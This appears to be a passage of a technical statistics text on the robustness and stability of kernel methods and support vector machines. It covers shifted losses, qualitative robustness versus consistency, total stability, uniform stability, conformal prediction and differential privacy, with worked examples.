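A smooth loss avoids these difficulties. Christmann and Steinwart also note, following Huber, that an M-estimator need not be approximately normal in large samples if a data value with positive probability lies exactly at a corner of $\psi$. Rounded outputs have such values, so a smooth loss like the logistic is a safe choice for computing standard errors.

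### Heavy tails and the shifted loss

The results so far require $Q$ to have finite expected losses. For a Lipschitz loss such as the absolute loss, this means that $|Y|$ has a finite mean. The Cauchy distribution violates this condition, and the abstract of *On consistency and robustness properties of Support Vector Machines for heavy-tailed distributions* lists several stable and extreme value distributions that also violate it.

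If one in a million outputs follows a Cauchy distribution, the expected absolute loss is infinite for every function in $H$, so there is nothing to minimise. Christmann and Steinwart set $f_{P,\lambda} = 0$ in such cases, so an arbitrarily small contamination can replace the fitted function with zero. They attribute the problem to the expected loss, which is a mean and therefore not robust. They conjecture that minimising the median loss instead would add robustness but make the computation harder.

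A simpler remedy is to subtract the loss of the zero function. The *shifted loss* is

$$L^*(x, y, t) = L(x, y, t) - L(x, y, 0).$$

For a Lipschitz loss, the shifted loss satisfies $|L^*(x, y, t)| \le |L|_1|t|$, a bound that does not depend on $y$. With a prediction of 2 and an output of 1,000,000, the absolute loss is 999,998 but the shifted loss is $-2$. If the kernel is bounded, so are the functions in $H$, and the expected shifted loss is finite for every data distribution. If the original expected loss was finite, the shift only subtracts a constant and does not change the minimiser. Losses on a sample are always finite, so the fitted function is the same with and without the shift, and existing software does not have to change.

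Van Messem and Christmann (2009), in *On Robustness Properties of Support Vector Machines for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, used the shifted loss to examine whether the condition on the mean of $|Y|$ was necessary. The later survey *A Review on Consistency and Robustness Properties of Support Vector Machines* reports that the theory now also covers heavy-tailed outputs. For the bound at a fixed share, this follows from the proof above, which uses only the derivative of the loss. The shift does not change that derivative, so with the shifted loss the bound $|L|_1\|k\|_\infty\varepsilon/\lambda$ holds for all $P$ and all $Q$.

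The shift does not make squared loss robust. Since $(y - t)^2 - y^2 = t^2 - 2ty$, the expected loss now requires only $|Y|$, rather than $Y^2$, to have a finite mean, but the derivative is still $-2(y - t)$, which is unbounded in $y$.

### Bounded losses in linear classifiers

Under a convex loss, a badly mislabelled example always keeps some pull. Two recent papers instead use losses that level off. Du and Yang (2026), in *Robust support vector model based on bounded asymmetric elastic net loss*, start from $u = 1 - y\,\beta^\top x$, where $\beta$ is the coefficient vector of a linear classifier. A convex loss $\ell(u)$, equal to $\frac p2u^2 + (1-p)u$ for $u \ge 0$, then goes into

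$$g(u) = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + \eta\,\ell(u)},$$

which never exceeds 1. They state that the resulting linear support vector machine has a bounded influence function. Du and Yang (2026), in *Sparse ε insensitive zone bounded asymmetric elastic net support vector machines*, make the same claim for a version that ignores values of $u$ within a tolerance band.

In both papers, the term that depends on the bad pair is, up to a constant matrix, $g'(u)\,y\,x$. The proofs rely on $g'(u)$ going to zero as $x$ grows, because $u$ grows too. This holds if $x$ moves away from the boundary between the classes, where $g'(u)$ falls like $1/|u|^3$ and more than offsets the factor $x$. But if $x$ moves along the boundary, $\beta^\top x$ stays at 0 and $u$ stays at 1, however long $x$ becomes. With $\eta = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, $g'(1) = 0.327$, so the term has length $0.327\,\|x\|$, which is unbounded. In the second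 paper, the term is also unbounded along any line on which $\beta^\top x$ is constant and $u$ is outside the tolerance band.

The claim is therefore false for unbounded inputs with two or more features. It holds if the inputs are bounded or if a bounded kernel replaces the linear one, but then the hinge loss also gives a bound.

The second difficulty is that the objective is no longer convex, which causes the same two problems as a redescending $\psi$. The matrix of second derivatives, which plays the role of $S$, can be close to singular, and there can be several local minima. The proofs assume only that the matrix is invertible, which rules out neither. (Both proofs also multiply by the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix where they should divide by it, which hides the effect of a nearly singular matrix.)

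A classifier's influence function can be zero everywhere even though slight contamination reverses its predictions. For example, let every input be $x = 1$, with label 1 in 50.1% of cases and label $-1$ in the rest. Let the loss be the bounded loss with $\eta = 1$, $p = 0.5$ and $\ell(u) = 0$ for $u < 0$, which is one of the settings in the first paper, and let the penalty be $0.05\beta^2$. The objective has two local minima, at $\beta = 1$ with value 0.3827 and at $\beta = -1$ with value 0.3840, so the classifier takes $\beta = 1$. Because the objective has a corner there, a small enough share of contamination at any single point leaves $\beta$ at exactly 1, and the influence function is therefore zero everywhere. But if slightly more than 0.2% of the data are replaced by examples with $x = 1$ and label $-1$, the other minimum becomes lower and $\beta$ jumps to $-1$.

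The hinge loss with the same penalty gives $\beta = 0.02$ on these data, which reflects how evenly the labels divide. With 1% contamination of the same kind, $\beta$ moves to $-0.08$, well within the limit of 0.2. Du and Yang report that their classifiers do better than earlier ones on noisy data, and nothing here contradicts those experiments. A bounded loss may well reduce the effect of distant mislabelled points in practice, but the argument that derived a bound for every $\varepsilon$ from bounded influence depends on convexity.

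## Qualitative robustness of kernel methods and its conflict with consistency

The bound $|L|_1\|k\|_\infty\varepsilon/\lambda$ limits how much a share $\varepsilon$ of bad data can change a kernel method's estimate, but it does not cover small errors in all observations, such as rounding. Hable and Christmann covered such errors by proving that kernel methods with a fixed $\lambda$ are qualitatively robust. They also showed that this property disappears when $\lambda$ goes to zero as the sample grows.

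### The theorem for a fixed λ

The theorem assumes a continuous loss that is convex and Lipschitz in the prediction, a bounded and continuous kernel, and the same $\lambda > 0$ at every sample size. The shifted loss ensures that the fitted function $f_{P,\lambda}$ exists for every data distribution $P$. Under these conditions, if $P^{(j)}$ converges weakly to $P$, then $f_{P^{(j)},\lambda}$ converges to $f_{P,\lambda}$ in the norm of $H$. By Hampel's theorem, in Cuevas's version for estimates that are functions, this continuity makes the method qualitatively robust at every $P$. The hinge, logistic, insensitive, Huber and pinball losses qualify. Squared loss does not qualify if the outputs are unbounded, and a polynomial kernel does not qualify if the inputs are unbounded.

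The proof is short when the loss has a continuous derivative. Let $h(x, y) = L'(y, f_{P,\lambda}(x))$ be the derivative of the loss at the predictions fitted to $P$. Subtracting the optimality equations for $P$ and for another distribution $Q$, and using convexity as in the proof of the contamination bound, gives

$$\|f_{Q,\lambda} - f_{P,\lambda}\|_H \le \frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\big\|E_Q[h\Phi] - E_P[h\Phi]\big\|_H.$$

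Hable and Christmann use a version with $1/\lambda$ in front, and a theorem about integrals of $H$-valued functions to show that the right side goes to zero. One can also see this by expanding the square of the norm on the right. With $g(z, z') = h(z)h(z')k(x, x')$, it equals

$$E_{Q\times Q}[g] - 2E_{Q\times P}[g] + E_{P\times P}[g],$$

where $Q \times P$ stands for drawing $z$ from $Q$ and $z'$ independently from $P$. The function $g$ is bounded and continuous. If $Q$ converges weakly to $P$, the distributions of the pairs converge weakly too, so all three expectations approach the same value and the sum goes to zero.

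The inequality also bounds the effect of small errors. Suppose every output shifts up by 0.05, the kernel is Gaussian and the loss is the logistic loss for regression, whose derivative changes at a rate of at most 1/2. The shift then changes $h$ by at most 0.025 at each observation, so with $\lambda = 0.05$ no prediction changes by more than $0.025/0.1 = 0.25$.

For losses with kinks, the function $h$ jumps and the short proof fails. With absolute loss, if every output is 0, the fitted function is 0. If all outputs then increase by 0.01, every observation lies above the original prediction of 0, and $h$ jumps to $-1$ everywhere. At $\lambda = 0.05$ the inequality then allows a change of up to 10, although the fit changes very little (by 0.01 if all inputs are equal).

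The general proof therefore works with the losses themselves, not their derivatives. Its main ingredients are as follows.

- All fitted functions have norm at most $|L|_1\|k\|_\infty/\lambda$, whatever the distribution. Functions in such a ball are uniformly bounded, and because the kernel is continuous they vary at a common rate near each input.
- A weakly convergent sequence of distributions keeps nearly all its mass in one compact set. On that set the common rate makes the expected shifted losses of all functions in the ball converge together, and outside it the shifted losses are bounded and have little weight.
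- The penalised risk has a unique minimiser.

Hable and Christmann then take a subsequence of the fitted functions whose inner products with every element of $H$ converge, show that its limit minimises the penalised risk under $P$, and deduce convergence in norm. A quicker way to finish uses the penalty, which makes the penalised risk of a function at distance $d$ from the minimiser at least $\lambda d^2$ above the minimum. If the risks of all functions in the ball change by at most $\eta$ between $P$ and $Q$, the function fitted to $Q$ has a penalised risk under $P$ within $2\eta$ of the minimum, so its distance from $f_{P,\lambda}$ is at most $\sqrt{2\eta/\lambda}$.

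The fitted function is also continuous in the $n$ data points, so robustness holds at every sample size, not just from some $n_0$ on. The fitting problem is *well-posed* in Jacques Hadamard's sense because its solution exists, is unique and depends continuously on the data.

Weak continuity also implies that the function fitted to the sample converges to $f_{P,\lambda}$ with probability 1, because empirical distributions converge weakly to $P$ with probability 1. The method is therefore consistent for $f_{P,\lambda}$ but not for the best possible predictor. Since $f_{P,\lambda}$ is shrunk towards zero by the penalty, it generally has a higher risk than the lowest possible, and collecting more data does not remove this gap.

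### Letting λ go to zero

Hable and Christmann show, under very mild conditions, that the method is not qualitatively robust if $\lambda_n$ goes to zero, however slowly, as the sample size $n$ grows. The loss must be convex and the kernel bounded. There must also be two inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$ and a function in $H$ that is zero at $x_0$ but not at $x_1$. Finally, the loss for predicting 0 at $x_1$ when the output is 1 must be positive.

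The counterexample starts from a source $P_0$ that always produces the pair $(x_0, 0)$, so the fitted function is zero at every sample size. Changing a share $\varepsilon$ of the data to $(x_1, 1)$ moves the source by at most $\varepsilon$ in the Prokhorov metric. Some function $\tilde f$ in $H$ has $\tilde f(x_0) = 0$ and $\tilde f(x_1) = 1$. It fits the data perfectly, so its penalised loss is $\lambda_n\|\tilde f\|_H^2$, which goes to zero. A function whose prediction at $x_1$ stays well below 1 has a loss of at least some fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$ in large samples. Eventually $\tilde f$ has a smaller penalised loss than any such function, so the method must predict a value near 1 at $x_1$.

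The calculation is easy with squared loss and a Gaussian kernel if the two inputs are so far apart that $k(x_0, x_1)$ is practically zero. The fitted function is then $a\,\Phi(x_1)$, where $a$ minimises $\varepsilon(1 - a)^2 + \lambda a^2$, so

$$f(x_1) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \lambda}.$$

With absolute loss, $a$ minimises $\varepsilon|1 - a| + \lambda a^2$ instead, which gives $\varepsilon/(2\lambda)$ or 1, whichever is smaller. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ the predictions at $x_1$ are:

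| $\lambda$ | Squared loss | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

All of these would be 0 without the bad data. A Lipschitz loss does not help, because there are no good data near $x_1$ to offset the bad ones. Only the penalty limits the prediction, and it stops doing so once $\lambda$ is well below the share of bad data.

For every $\varepsilon > 0$, then, the fitted function approaches a function with norm 1 as $n$ grows, while under $P_0$ it stays at zero. The Prokhorov distance between the distributions of the two estimates tends to 1, so no $\varepsilon$ is small enough to satisfy Hampel's definition. A similar counterexample works for classification with labels $-1$ and $1$.

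The failure can take a very large sample to appear. With $\lambda_n = n^{-1/4}$, squared loss and 1% bad data, $f(x_1)$ is 0.09 at $n = 10{,}000$ and 0.24 at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, and reaches 0.5 only at $n = 100{,}000{,}000$. Conversely, absolute loss with $\lambda$ fixed at one in a million is qualitatively robust by the theorem, but in this example two bad observations per million are enough to move $f(x_1)$ from 0 to 1. At a given sample size, the ratio of $\varepsilon$ to $\lambda$ is more informative than whether $\lambda$ would eventually go to zero.

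### Why consistency proofs let λ fall

A universally consistent method must reach the lowest possible risk for every data distribution. One of the two parts of a kernel method's error is the gap between $f_{P,\lambda}$ and the best predictor, which comes from the penalty and does not depend on $n$. To remove this gap for every $P$, the proofs use a space $H$ that can approximate any reasonable function, such as the Gaussian kernel's, and let $\lambda$ go to zero.

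The other part is sampling error. Putting the empirical distribution in place of $Q$ in the inequality above, we get an average of $n$ independent terms, each no longer than $|L|_1\|k\|_\infty$. The root mean square distance between the fitted function and $f_{P,\lambda}$ is therefore at most

$$\frac{|L|_1\,\|k\|_\infty}{2\lambda\sqrt n}.$$

This goes to zero if $\lambda_n$ falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, as $n^{-1/4}$ does, and both errors then vanish. Hable and Christmann note that all the universal consistency proofs they know of for support vector machines use a sequence $\lambda_n$ that goes to zero, so their counterexample applies to all of these methods.

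A method that avoids such a sequence still cannot be both universally consistent and robust. By the converse of Hampel's theorem, a robust estimator can be consistent only for a weakly continuous target, and the best predictor is not weakly continuous.

The two inputs already show this. One contaminated version of $P_0$ has a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs $(x_1, 1)$, and another has the same share of pairs $(x_1, -1)$. A method that is universally consistent for squared loss must eventually predict 1 at $x_1$ for the first version and $-1$ for the second, because these are the best predictions there. Both versions are within $\varepsilon$ of $P_0$, but the method's prediction at $x_1$ under $P_0$ cannot be close to both 1 and $-1$.

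The conflict remains if we measure the distance between two predictors by their average difference over the inputs, instead of their difference at a single input that almost never occurs. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the output is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of the input. The best prediction under squared loss is then 0 everywhere. Now divide the interval into 100 cells of width 0.01. In each cell, squeeze the inputs with output 1 into the left half and those with output $-1$ into the right half. No input moves by more than 0.005, and the inputs are still uniform overall. But the input now determines the output, and the best predictor alternates between 1 and $-1$ across 200 half-cells.

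In large samples, any universally consistent method, including one that averages over nearest neighbours, predicts values near 0 for the original source and near $\pm 1$ for the altered one, so the average difference between the two predictors approaches 1. With more cells, the shift in the inputs can be as small as we like. If a kernel method uses a fixed $\lambda$, its predictor changes little because a function that alternates so quickly has a very large norm in $H$.

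To be consistent, a method must thus learn every pattern in its data source, however rare or fine, whereas qualitative robustness requires it to ignore any pattern that a small enough error could have produced. We cannot tell from the data whether the pairs $(x_1, 1)$ are errors or a rare group of correct observations.

### What one can give up

The simplest response is to keep $\lambda$ above a fixed floor and accept the approximation error. If the 1% of pairs $(x_1, 1)$ are correct, the prediction 0.17 at $\lambda = 0.05$ is badly wrong for them, but the expected squared loss is only $0.01 \times 0.83^2 = 0.007$. The error introduced by robustness can therefore fall almost entirely on rare cases and barely affect the average loss.

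One can also let $\lambda_n$ go to zero and ask for protection only against a shrinking share of bad data. For a Lipschitz loss, the contamination bound keeps the change in the fitted function small as long as $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\lambda_n$. With a Gaussian kernel, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and $\lambda_n = n^{-1/4}$, the bound guarantees that no prediction changes by more than 0.1 if at most 100 of 10,000 observations are bad, or about 3,160 of a million. The number of bad observations allowed grows without limit as $n$ increases, but their share shrinks, here from 1% to about 0.3%. This protection is compatible with universal consistency, but it is weaker than Hampel's robustness, which requires a share that does not depend on $n$.

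A further possibility is to restrict the functions and the data sources. Zhang, Xu and Sun (2024), in *Statistical Robustness of Kernel Learning Estimator with Respect to Data Perturbation*, extend Guo and colleagues' results on the minimum loss to the fitted function. They keep the same kind of conditions: functions with norm at most $\beta$, a gauge function $\psi$ that bounds their losses, and data sources with a common bound on $\int \psi^\gamma\,dP$ for some $\gamma > 1$. The distance between sources is again $d_\psi$. For losses that are convex in the prediction, the theorem has two parts, and both guarantee robustness only from some sample size on:

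- If $\lambda_n$ falls to a positive floor $\tau$, the method is robust.
- If $\lambda_n$ falls to zero, the method is robust provided that the problem without a penalty has exactly one solution. Zhang and colleagues add that this includes $\lambda_n = 0$ throughout.

Squared loss qualifies if the outputs satisfy the moment condition. The uniqueness condition excludes the counterexample of Hable and Christmann, because every function with $f(x_0) = 0$ has zero loss under $P_0$ and the minimizer is therefore not unique.

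However, the result for $\lambda_n \to 0$ needs more than a bound on the norm. Zhang and colleagues state that it follows directly from the result for $\lambda_n$ with a positive lower bound $\tau$, but the error bound in that proof contains the factor $3/\tau$, which is infinite at $\tau = 0$. The proof also treats the permitted functions as a compact set in the norm of $H$, but a ball in an infinite-dimensional space is not compact.

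For example, let the inputs be uniform between 0 and 1 and all outputs 0, with squared loss, a Gaussian kernel and $\lambda = 0$. The only solution is the zero function. Now add a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs $(0.5, 1)$. Functions in $H$ with a narrow peak at 0.5 make the expected loss arbitrarily small, but none makes it zero, because a continuous function cannot be 1 at 0.5 and 0 almost everywhere else. The problem therefore has no solution in all of $H$, and by convexity the best function in the ball lies on its boundary. This function has norm $\beta$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$, so it does not approach the zero function in $H$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

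Its predictions do approach zero, because a norm of $\beta$ limits how steep a function's peak can be. More generally, if the inputs lie in a closed and bounded set, the functions in the ball form a compact set when we measure distance by the largest difference in prediction. The claim for $\lambda_n \to 0$ is then correct in that distance.

This restores robustness, but the method loses universality. A method restricted to the ball can reach the lowest possible risk only if functions with norm at most $\beta$ have risks arbitrarily close to it. The bound $\beta$ serves the same purpose as the lower bound on $\lambda$, and letting $\beta$ grow to infinity with the sample size would bring back the conflict between robustness and consistency.

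For smooth losses, convex or not, Zhang and colleagues also bound the distance between the distributions of the two estimates. Under further conditions, this distance is at most a constant times the Kantorovich distance between the data sources, at every sample size. Like Guo and colleagues' similar bound for the minimum loss, this bound is useful only for small errors.

### Changing the data, λ and the kernel together

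So far $\lambda$ and the kernel have not depended on the data. In practice users choose both by trying several candidates on the data, so contamination can change them too. In *Total stability of kernel methods*, Christmann, Xiang and Zhou (2017) therefore ask how far the fitted function moves when the distribution, $\lambda$ and the kernel all change at once.

Their first theorem bounds the largest change in any prediction, but it requires a differentiable loss and $\lambda > \frac12\|k\|_\infty^2|L'|_1$, where $|L'|_1$ is the Lipschitz constant of the derivative. With a Gaussian kernel, $\lambda$ must exceed 0.5 for Huber's loss with its usual scaling and 0.25 for the logistic loss in regression. A second theorem holds for every positive $\lambda$, but only if one of the two function spaces contains the other.

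Köhler and Christmann (2021), in *Total Stability of SVMs and Localized SVMs*, removed these restrictions. For any convex Lipschitz loss and bounded kernels $k_1$ and $k_2$ (with separable function spaces), they prove

$$\sup_x |f_1(x) - f_2(x)| \le \frac{|L|_1}{\tau}\left(\kappa^2\|P_1 - P_2\|_{tv} + \frac{\kappa^2}{\tau}|\lambda_1 - \lambda_2| + \frac12 D + \kappa\sqrt{D}\right).$$

Here $\tau$ is the smaller of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, $\kappa$ is the larger of $\|k_1\|_\infty$ and $\|k_2\|_\infty$, and $D$ is the largest difference between the values of the two kernels. The norm $\|P_1 - P_2\|_{tv}$ is twice the total variation distance, so contaminating a share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution contributes at most $2\varepsilon$.

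Suppose 1% of the data are bad, $\lambda$ rises from 0.05 to 0.055, and the parameter $\gamma$ of a Gaussian kernel rises by 10%. The kernel values then differ by at most 0.035. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bad data contribute 0.4 to the bound, the change in $\lambda$ contributes 2.0, and the change in the kernel contributes 4.1. The total of 6.5 is of little use because all predictions already lie between $-10$ and 10.

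For the change in $\lambda$ alone, Christmann and colleagues have a sharper result for losses with a Lipschitz derivative:

$$\|f_{P,\lambda} - f_{P,\mu}\|_H \le \frac12\left(\frac{\max(\lambda, \mu)}{\min(\lambda, \mu)} - 1\right)\big(\|f_{P,\lambda}\|_H + \|f_{P,\mu}\|_H\big).$$

If $\lambda$ changes by 10%, the fitted function changes by at most about a tenth of its norm. In the example, this change cannot exceed 0.95, and it is usually far smaller because fitted functions rarely have the largest possible norm.

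The results also cover kernels with many adjustable parameters, such as the hierarchical Gaussian kernel, which combines simpler kernels in layers, somewhat like a deep neural network. Christmann and colleagues show that, for bounded inputs and suitably scaled weights, this kernel changes at most in proportion to the change in its weights.

None of these theorems bounds how far bad data can move the chosen $\lambda$. If $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.005$ perform almost equally well on held-out data, a few bad observations can decide which one is chosen. The general bound allows predictions to change by 1,800 between these two values, although no prediction can exceed 100 in absolute value. Total stability is informative only when the procedure for selecting $\lambda$ is also stable.

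Total variation is also a stricter measure of closeness than the Prokhorov metric. When a laboratory rounds continuous measurements, the total variation distance between the original and rounded distributions is 1, the maximum, so the bound is again uninformative. Total stability therefore supplements qualitative robustness but does not imply it.

Köhler and Christmann's result also does not resolve the conflict with consistency. They wanted a result for all positive $\lambda$ because consistency requires $\lambda_n$ to go to zero. Their bound holds at each $\lambda_n$, but it grows without limit along the sequence because of the factor $1/\tau$.

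### Pairwise learning

Some methods learn from comparisons between observations. A ranking method, for instance, may learn to predict the difference between two outputs. A typical *pairwise loss* for two observations $(x, y)$ and $(\tilde x, \tilde y)$ is $\rho\big((y - f(x)) - (\tilde y - f(\tilde x))\big)$, and the method minimises the average loss over all pairs plus the usual penalty.

Christmann and colleagues also prove total stability for such pairwise methods. For convex Lipschitz $\rho$ and nested function spaces, the result covers every positive $\lambda$, and the constant in front of the total variation term is four times as large as for ordinary losses. One factor of two arises because bad observations making up 1% of the data affect about 2% of the pairs, and the other because each pair involves two predictions.

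Qualitative robustness also extends to pairwise losses. If $P^{(j)}$ converges weakly to $P$, the joint distribution of two independent draws from $P^{(j)}$ converges weakly to that of two independent draws from $P$. The general proof therefore works with pairs of observations in place of single ones, for any continuous pairwise loss that is Lipschitz and jointly convex in the two predictions.

### Localised methods

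Fitting a kernel method to a very large dataset is slow because the computing time grows faster than the number of observations. A *localised* method divides the input space into regions, fits a separate function in each and combines the functions, using weights where regions overlap. Each region can have its own $\lambda$ and kernel, which helps if the relation between input and output is smooth in some places and irregular in others.

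If the regions are fixed, Köhler and Christmann show that the largest change in any prediction is at most the largest of the bounds for the separate regions. Each of these bounds uses the distribution of the data within its region, and this makes a considerable difference. Suppose a region contains 2% of the good data, and 1% of all observations are bad and fall into it. The share of bad data in that region is then

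$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 34\%.$$

At $\lambda = 0.05$ the contamination bound for the region is about 6.7, compared with 0.2 for a single function fitted to all the data. However, contamination there does not affect regions that do not overlap with it.

Small input errors can also move observations across a border. Small enough errors do no harm if the border has probability zero under $P$. But if many inputs lie exactly on the border, as can happen with rounded values, an arbitrarily small shift can move them all into the neighbouring region, and the method may not be qualitatively robust at that $P$.

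The regions often depend on the data, for example when a decision tree chooses them. Köhler and Christmann consider inputs that are uniform between $-1$ and 1, with an output equal to the sign of the input plus noise. One localised method places the border between regions at 0, and the other places it at 0.05. For inputs between these two values, the predictions differ by up to about 0.95, because one method assigns these inputs to the right-hand region and the other to the left. The average difference over all inputs is only about 0.06.

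When the borders of the regions move, there is therefore no useful bound on the largest change in a prediction. Köhler and Christmann instead bound the average change by a sum that includes a measure of how much the two sets of regions differ. They add that this helps only if the procedure that chooses the regions is also robust.

The conflict with consistency is easy to see in localised methods. According to Köhler and Christmann, Alon Zakai and Ya'acov Ritov showed in 2009 that every consistent learning method must behave locally. If the prediction at $x$ depends mostly on the data near $x$, and this neighbourhood shrinks as the sample grows, bad data that make up only a small share of the whole sample can eventually form the majority near $x$.

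### Bootstrap estimates

If $\lambda$ is fixed and the conditions of Hable and Christmann's theorem hold, the bootstrap estimate of the fitted function's distribution is also qualitatively robust.

If $Q$ is close to $P$ and $n$ is large, the empirical distribution $Q_n$ is also close to $P$ with high probability, by the probabilistic part of Hampel's theorem. Bootstrap samples are drawn independently from $Q_n$. Since the method is qualitatively robust at $P$, the function fitted to these samples has a distribution close to the one it has under samples from $P$. The same is true if the data come from $P$ itself, so the bootstrap estimates under $P$ and $Q$ are close to each other. In small samples, the bootstrap estimate depends continuously on the data points because the fitted function does.

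Like qualitative robustness in general, this result does not limit the relative change in the spread of an estimate, so bad data could still double bootstrap standard errors in a large sample. With $\lambda_n \to 0$, even this guarantee fails. In the example with two inputs, the share of pairs $(x_1, 1)$ is close to $\varepsilon$ in nearly every bootstrap sample from a large contaminated dataset, so nearly every refitted function predicts a value near 1 at $x_1$. The bootstrap standard error at $x_1$ is therefore small, even though the prediction there depends entirely on the bad data.

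## Stability, privacy and adversarial contamination of a given dataset

Hampel's two notions describe how an estimate responds when the distribution behind the data changes. But an analyst usually has a single dataset and may want to know how the result would change if some of its records were different. Computer scientists have proved guarantees about this, originally for purposes that had little to do with gross errors.

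### Uniform stability

In 2002 Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff studied learning methods for which no single training point matters much. A method is *uniformly stable* with constant $\beta$ if, for every dataset $D$ of size $n$ and every $D'$ that differs from it in one point,

$$|L(y, f_D(x)) - L(y, f_{D'}(x))| \le \beta \quad \text{for every pair } (x, y).$$

(They removed a point instead of replacing it, which changes $\beta$ by at most a factor of two.)

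They wanted to bound the gap between a predictor's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. Suppose we replace the training point $z_i$ with a fresh point $z$ and refit. By symmetry, the new predictor's expected loss at $z$ equals the old predictor's expected loss at $z_i$, each being a training point for its predictor. The two predictors' losses at $z$ differ by at most $\beta$, so the old predictor's expected loss on new data exceeds its expected training loss by at most $\beta$.

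For a kernel method with a convex Lipschitz loss, $\beta$ is of order $1/(\lambda n)$. Let $D$ and $D'$ differ in $k$ of their $n$ points, let $f$ and $f'$ be the fitted functions, and let $R$ and $R'$ be the average losses over the two datasets. As before, a function at distance $d$ from the minimiser has a penalised loss at least $\lambda d^2$ above the minimum. If we apply this to both datasets and add the results, the penalties cancel:

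$$2\lambda\|f' - f\|_H^2 \le R(f') - R(f) + R'(f) - R'(f').$$

Points that belong to both datasets cancel as well. Each of the remaining $2k$ points contributes at most $|L|_1\kappa\|f' - f\|_H/n$, where $\kappa$ is the largest length of a feature vector $\Phi(x)$. Hence

$$\|f' - f\|_H \le \frac{|L|_1\,\kappa\,k}{\lambda n}.$$

Each prediction changes by at most $\kappa$ times this amount, and each loss by at most $|L|_1\kappa$ times it. For $k = 1$ this gives $\beta = |L|_1^2\kappa^2/(\lambda n)$.

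Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) prove a more general version in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*. If a method reweights a biased sample and the weights are slightly wrong, the loss at any test point changes by at most $|L|_1^2\kappa^2/(2\lambda)$ times the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. Replacing $k$ of $n$ points changes the weights by $2k/n$ in total, which gives the same bound.

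With a Gaussian kernel, a Lipschitz constant of 1, $\lambda = 0.05$ and $n = 1000$, replacing one point changes any prediction or loss by at most 0.02. Replacing ten points changes them by at most 0.2, and replacing a hundred by at most 2. If all 1,000 points are replaced, the bound is 20, which is the width of the range from $-10$ to 10 that contains every prediction.

The bound for ten points equals the earlier one for 1% contamination, but it covers more cases because the $k$ points can be arbitrary, even chosen by someone who has seen the data.

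Multiplying the bound for one point by $n$ gives a bound of 20 on this method's sensitivity curve. In general, however, a bounded sensitivity curve is a weaker property than uniform stability, because the bound may hold at one dataset and fail at another. Suppose a data-entry form accepts only lengths between 0 and 10 metres. At the laboratory's four lengths, the sensitivity curve of the median stays between $-0.25$ and $0.25$. But if 501 of 1,001 lengths are 0 and the other 500 are 10, changing a single 0 to 10 moves the median from 0 to 10. The median's worst-case change is therefore 10 at every odd sample size, while the mean's is $10/n$. The mean is the better estimator by the standard of uniform stability, although 5% of entries at the upper limit usually distort it far more than they distort the median.

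Uniform stability does not imply qualitative robustness either. Kernel methods with $\lambda_n = n^{-1/4}$ are not qualitatively robust, yet $\beta = n^{-3/4}$ goes to zero. At $n = 10^8$, one bad point changes a prediction by at most a millionth. For 1% of the points, which is a million, the bound is 1, and the prediction does change by 0.5 in the earlier example with two inputs and absolute loss. Stability of this kind limits the effect of a fixed number of points, while Hampel's robustness limits the effect of a fixed share of the dataset.

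### Contaminated training data in conformal prediction

For a fixed $\lambda$, the bound for $k$ points does cover the case where $k$ is a fixed share of the dataset. *Split Conformal Interval Length Under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) uses a bound of this type to study prediction intervals. In *split conformal prediction*, one fits a predictor to part of the data and computes its absolute errors on the rest, the calibration set. The interval for a new input is the prediction plus or minus roughly the 90th percentile of these errors. If the calibration data and the new observation come from the same source, the interval contains the true output at least 90% of the time even when the predictor is poor, although a poor predictor makes the intervals long.

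Under the paper's condition, replacing any $k$ of the $n$ training points changes each prediction by at most $Ck/n$, with the same $C$ for all datasets and all $n$. Kernel methods with a fixed $\lambda$ satisfy this condition with $C = |L|_1\kappa^2/\lambda$, which is 20 in the example above. The paper's own example, linear quantile regression with a squared penalty and bounded inputs, is a special case.

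Now let each training point be bad with probability $\varepsilon$. If no prediction moves by more than some amount, neither does any calibration error, and so neither does their 90th percentile. The number of bad points is at most $n(\varepsilon + \sqrt{\ln n/n})$, except with probability $1/n^2$. The half-width of the interval therefore changes by at most

$$C\left(\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n}}\right),$$

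whatever the bad data are. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, $n = 1000$ and $C = 20$, this is 1.86. Most of it comes from the crude allowance for chance. The exact binomial distribution gives at most 28 bad points with the same confidence, and hence a change of at most 0.56.

Contamination of the calibration set, by contrast, shifts the percentile directly. If the clean errors are standard normal, the half-width of a 90% interval is 1.645. In a large calibration set, 5% of huge errors raise it to 1.94, and 10% make it infinite. The paper's full bound therefore requires the share of bad calibration data to be below the 10% of misses that the interval allows. It also assumes that the clean errors have a density bounded away from zero near the percentile, and that the predictor fitted to clean data converges uniformly as the sample grows.

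The full bound compares the interval with the one the same method would give with unlimited clean data. This second interval may be long if the penalty is large.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result. A randomised algorithm $A$ is $(a, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and every set $S$ of outputs,

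$$\Pr(A(D) \in S) \le e^a \Pr(A(D') \in S) + \delta.$$

Papers on privacy usually write $\varepsilon$ for $a$. Privacy is *pure* if $\delta = 0$ and *approximate* otherwise. Under pure privacy with $a = 0.5$, changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any output by at most 1.65.

The simplest private algorithm adds random noise to an estimate. Suppose one record can change the estimate by at most $\Delta$, whatever the dataset. Noise with density proportional to $e^{-a|u|/\Delta}$ then gives pure privacy, because shifting this density by $\Delta$ changes it by at most a factor of $e^a$. For a kernel method's prediction at one fixed input, $\Delta$ is the stability bound. With $\lambda = 0.05$, $n = 1000$ and $a = 0.5$, the noise has a typical size of 0.04. Limiting the influence of each record therefore reduces the noise needed for privacy, as well as improving robustness.

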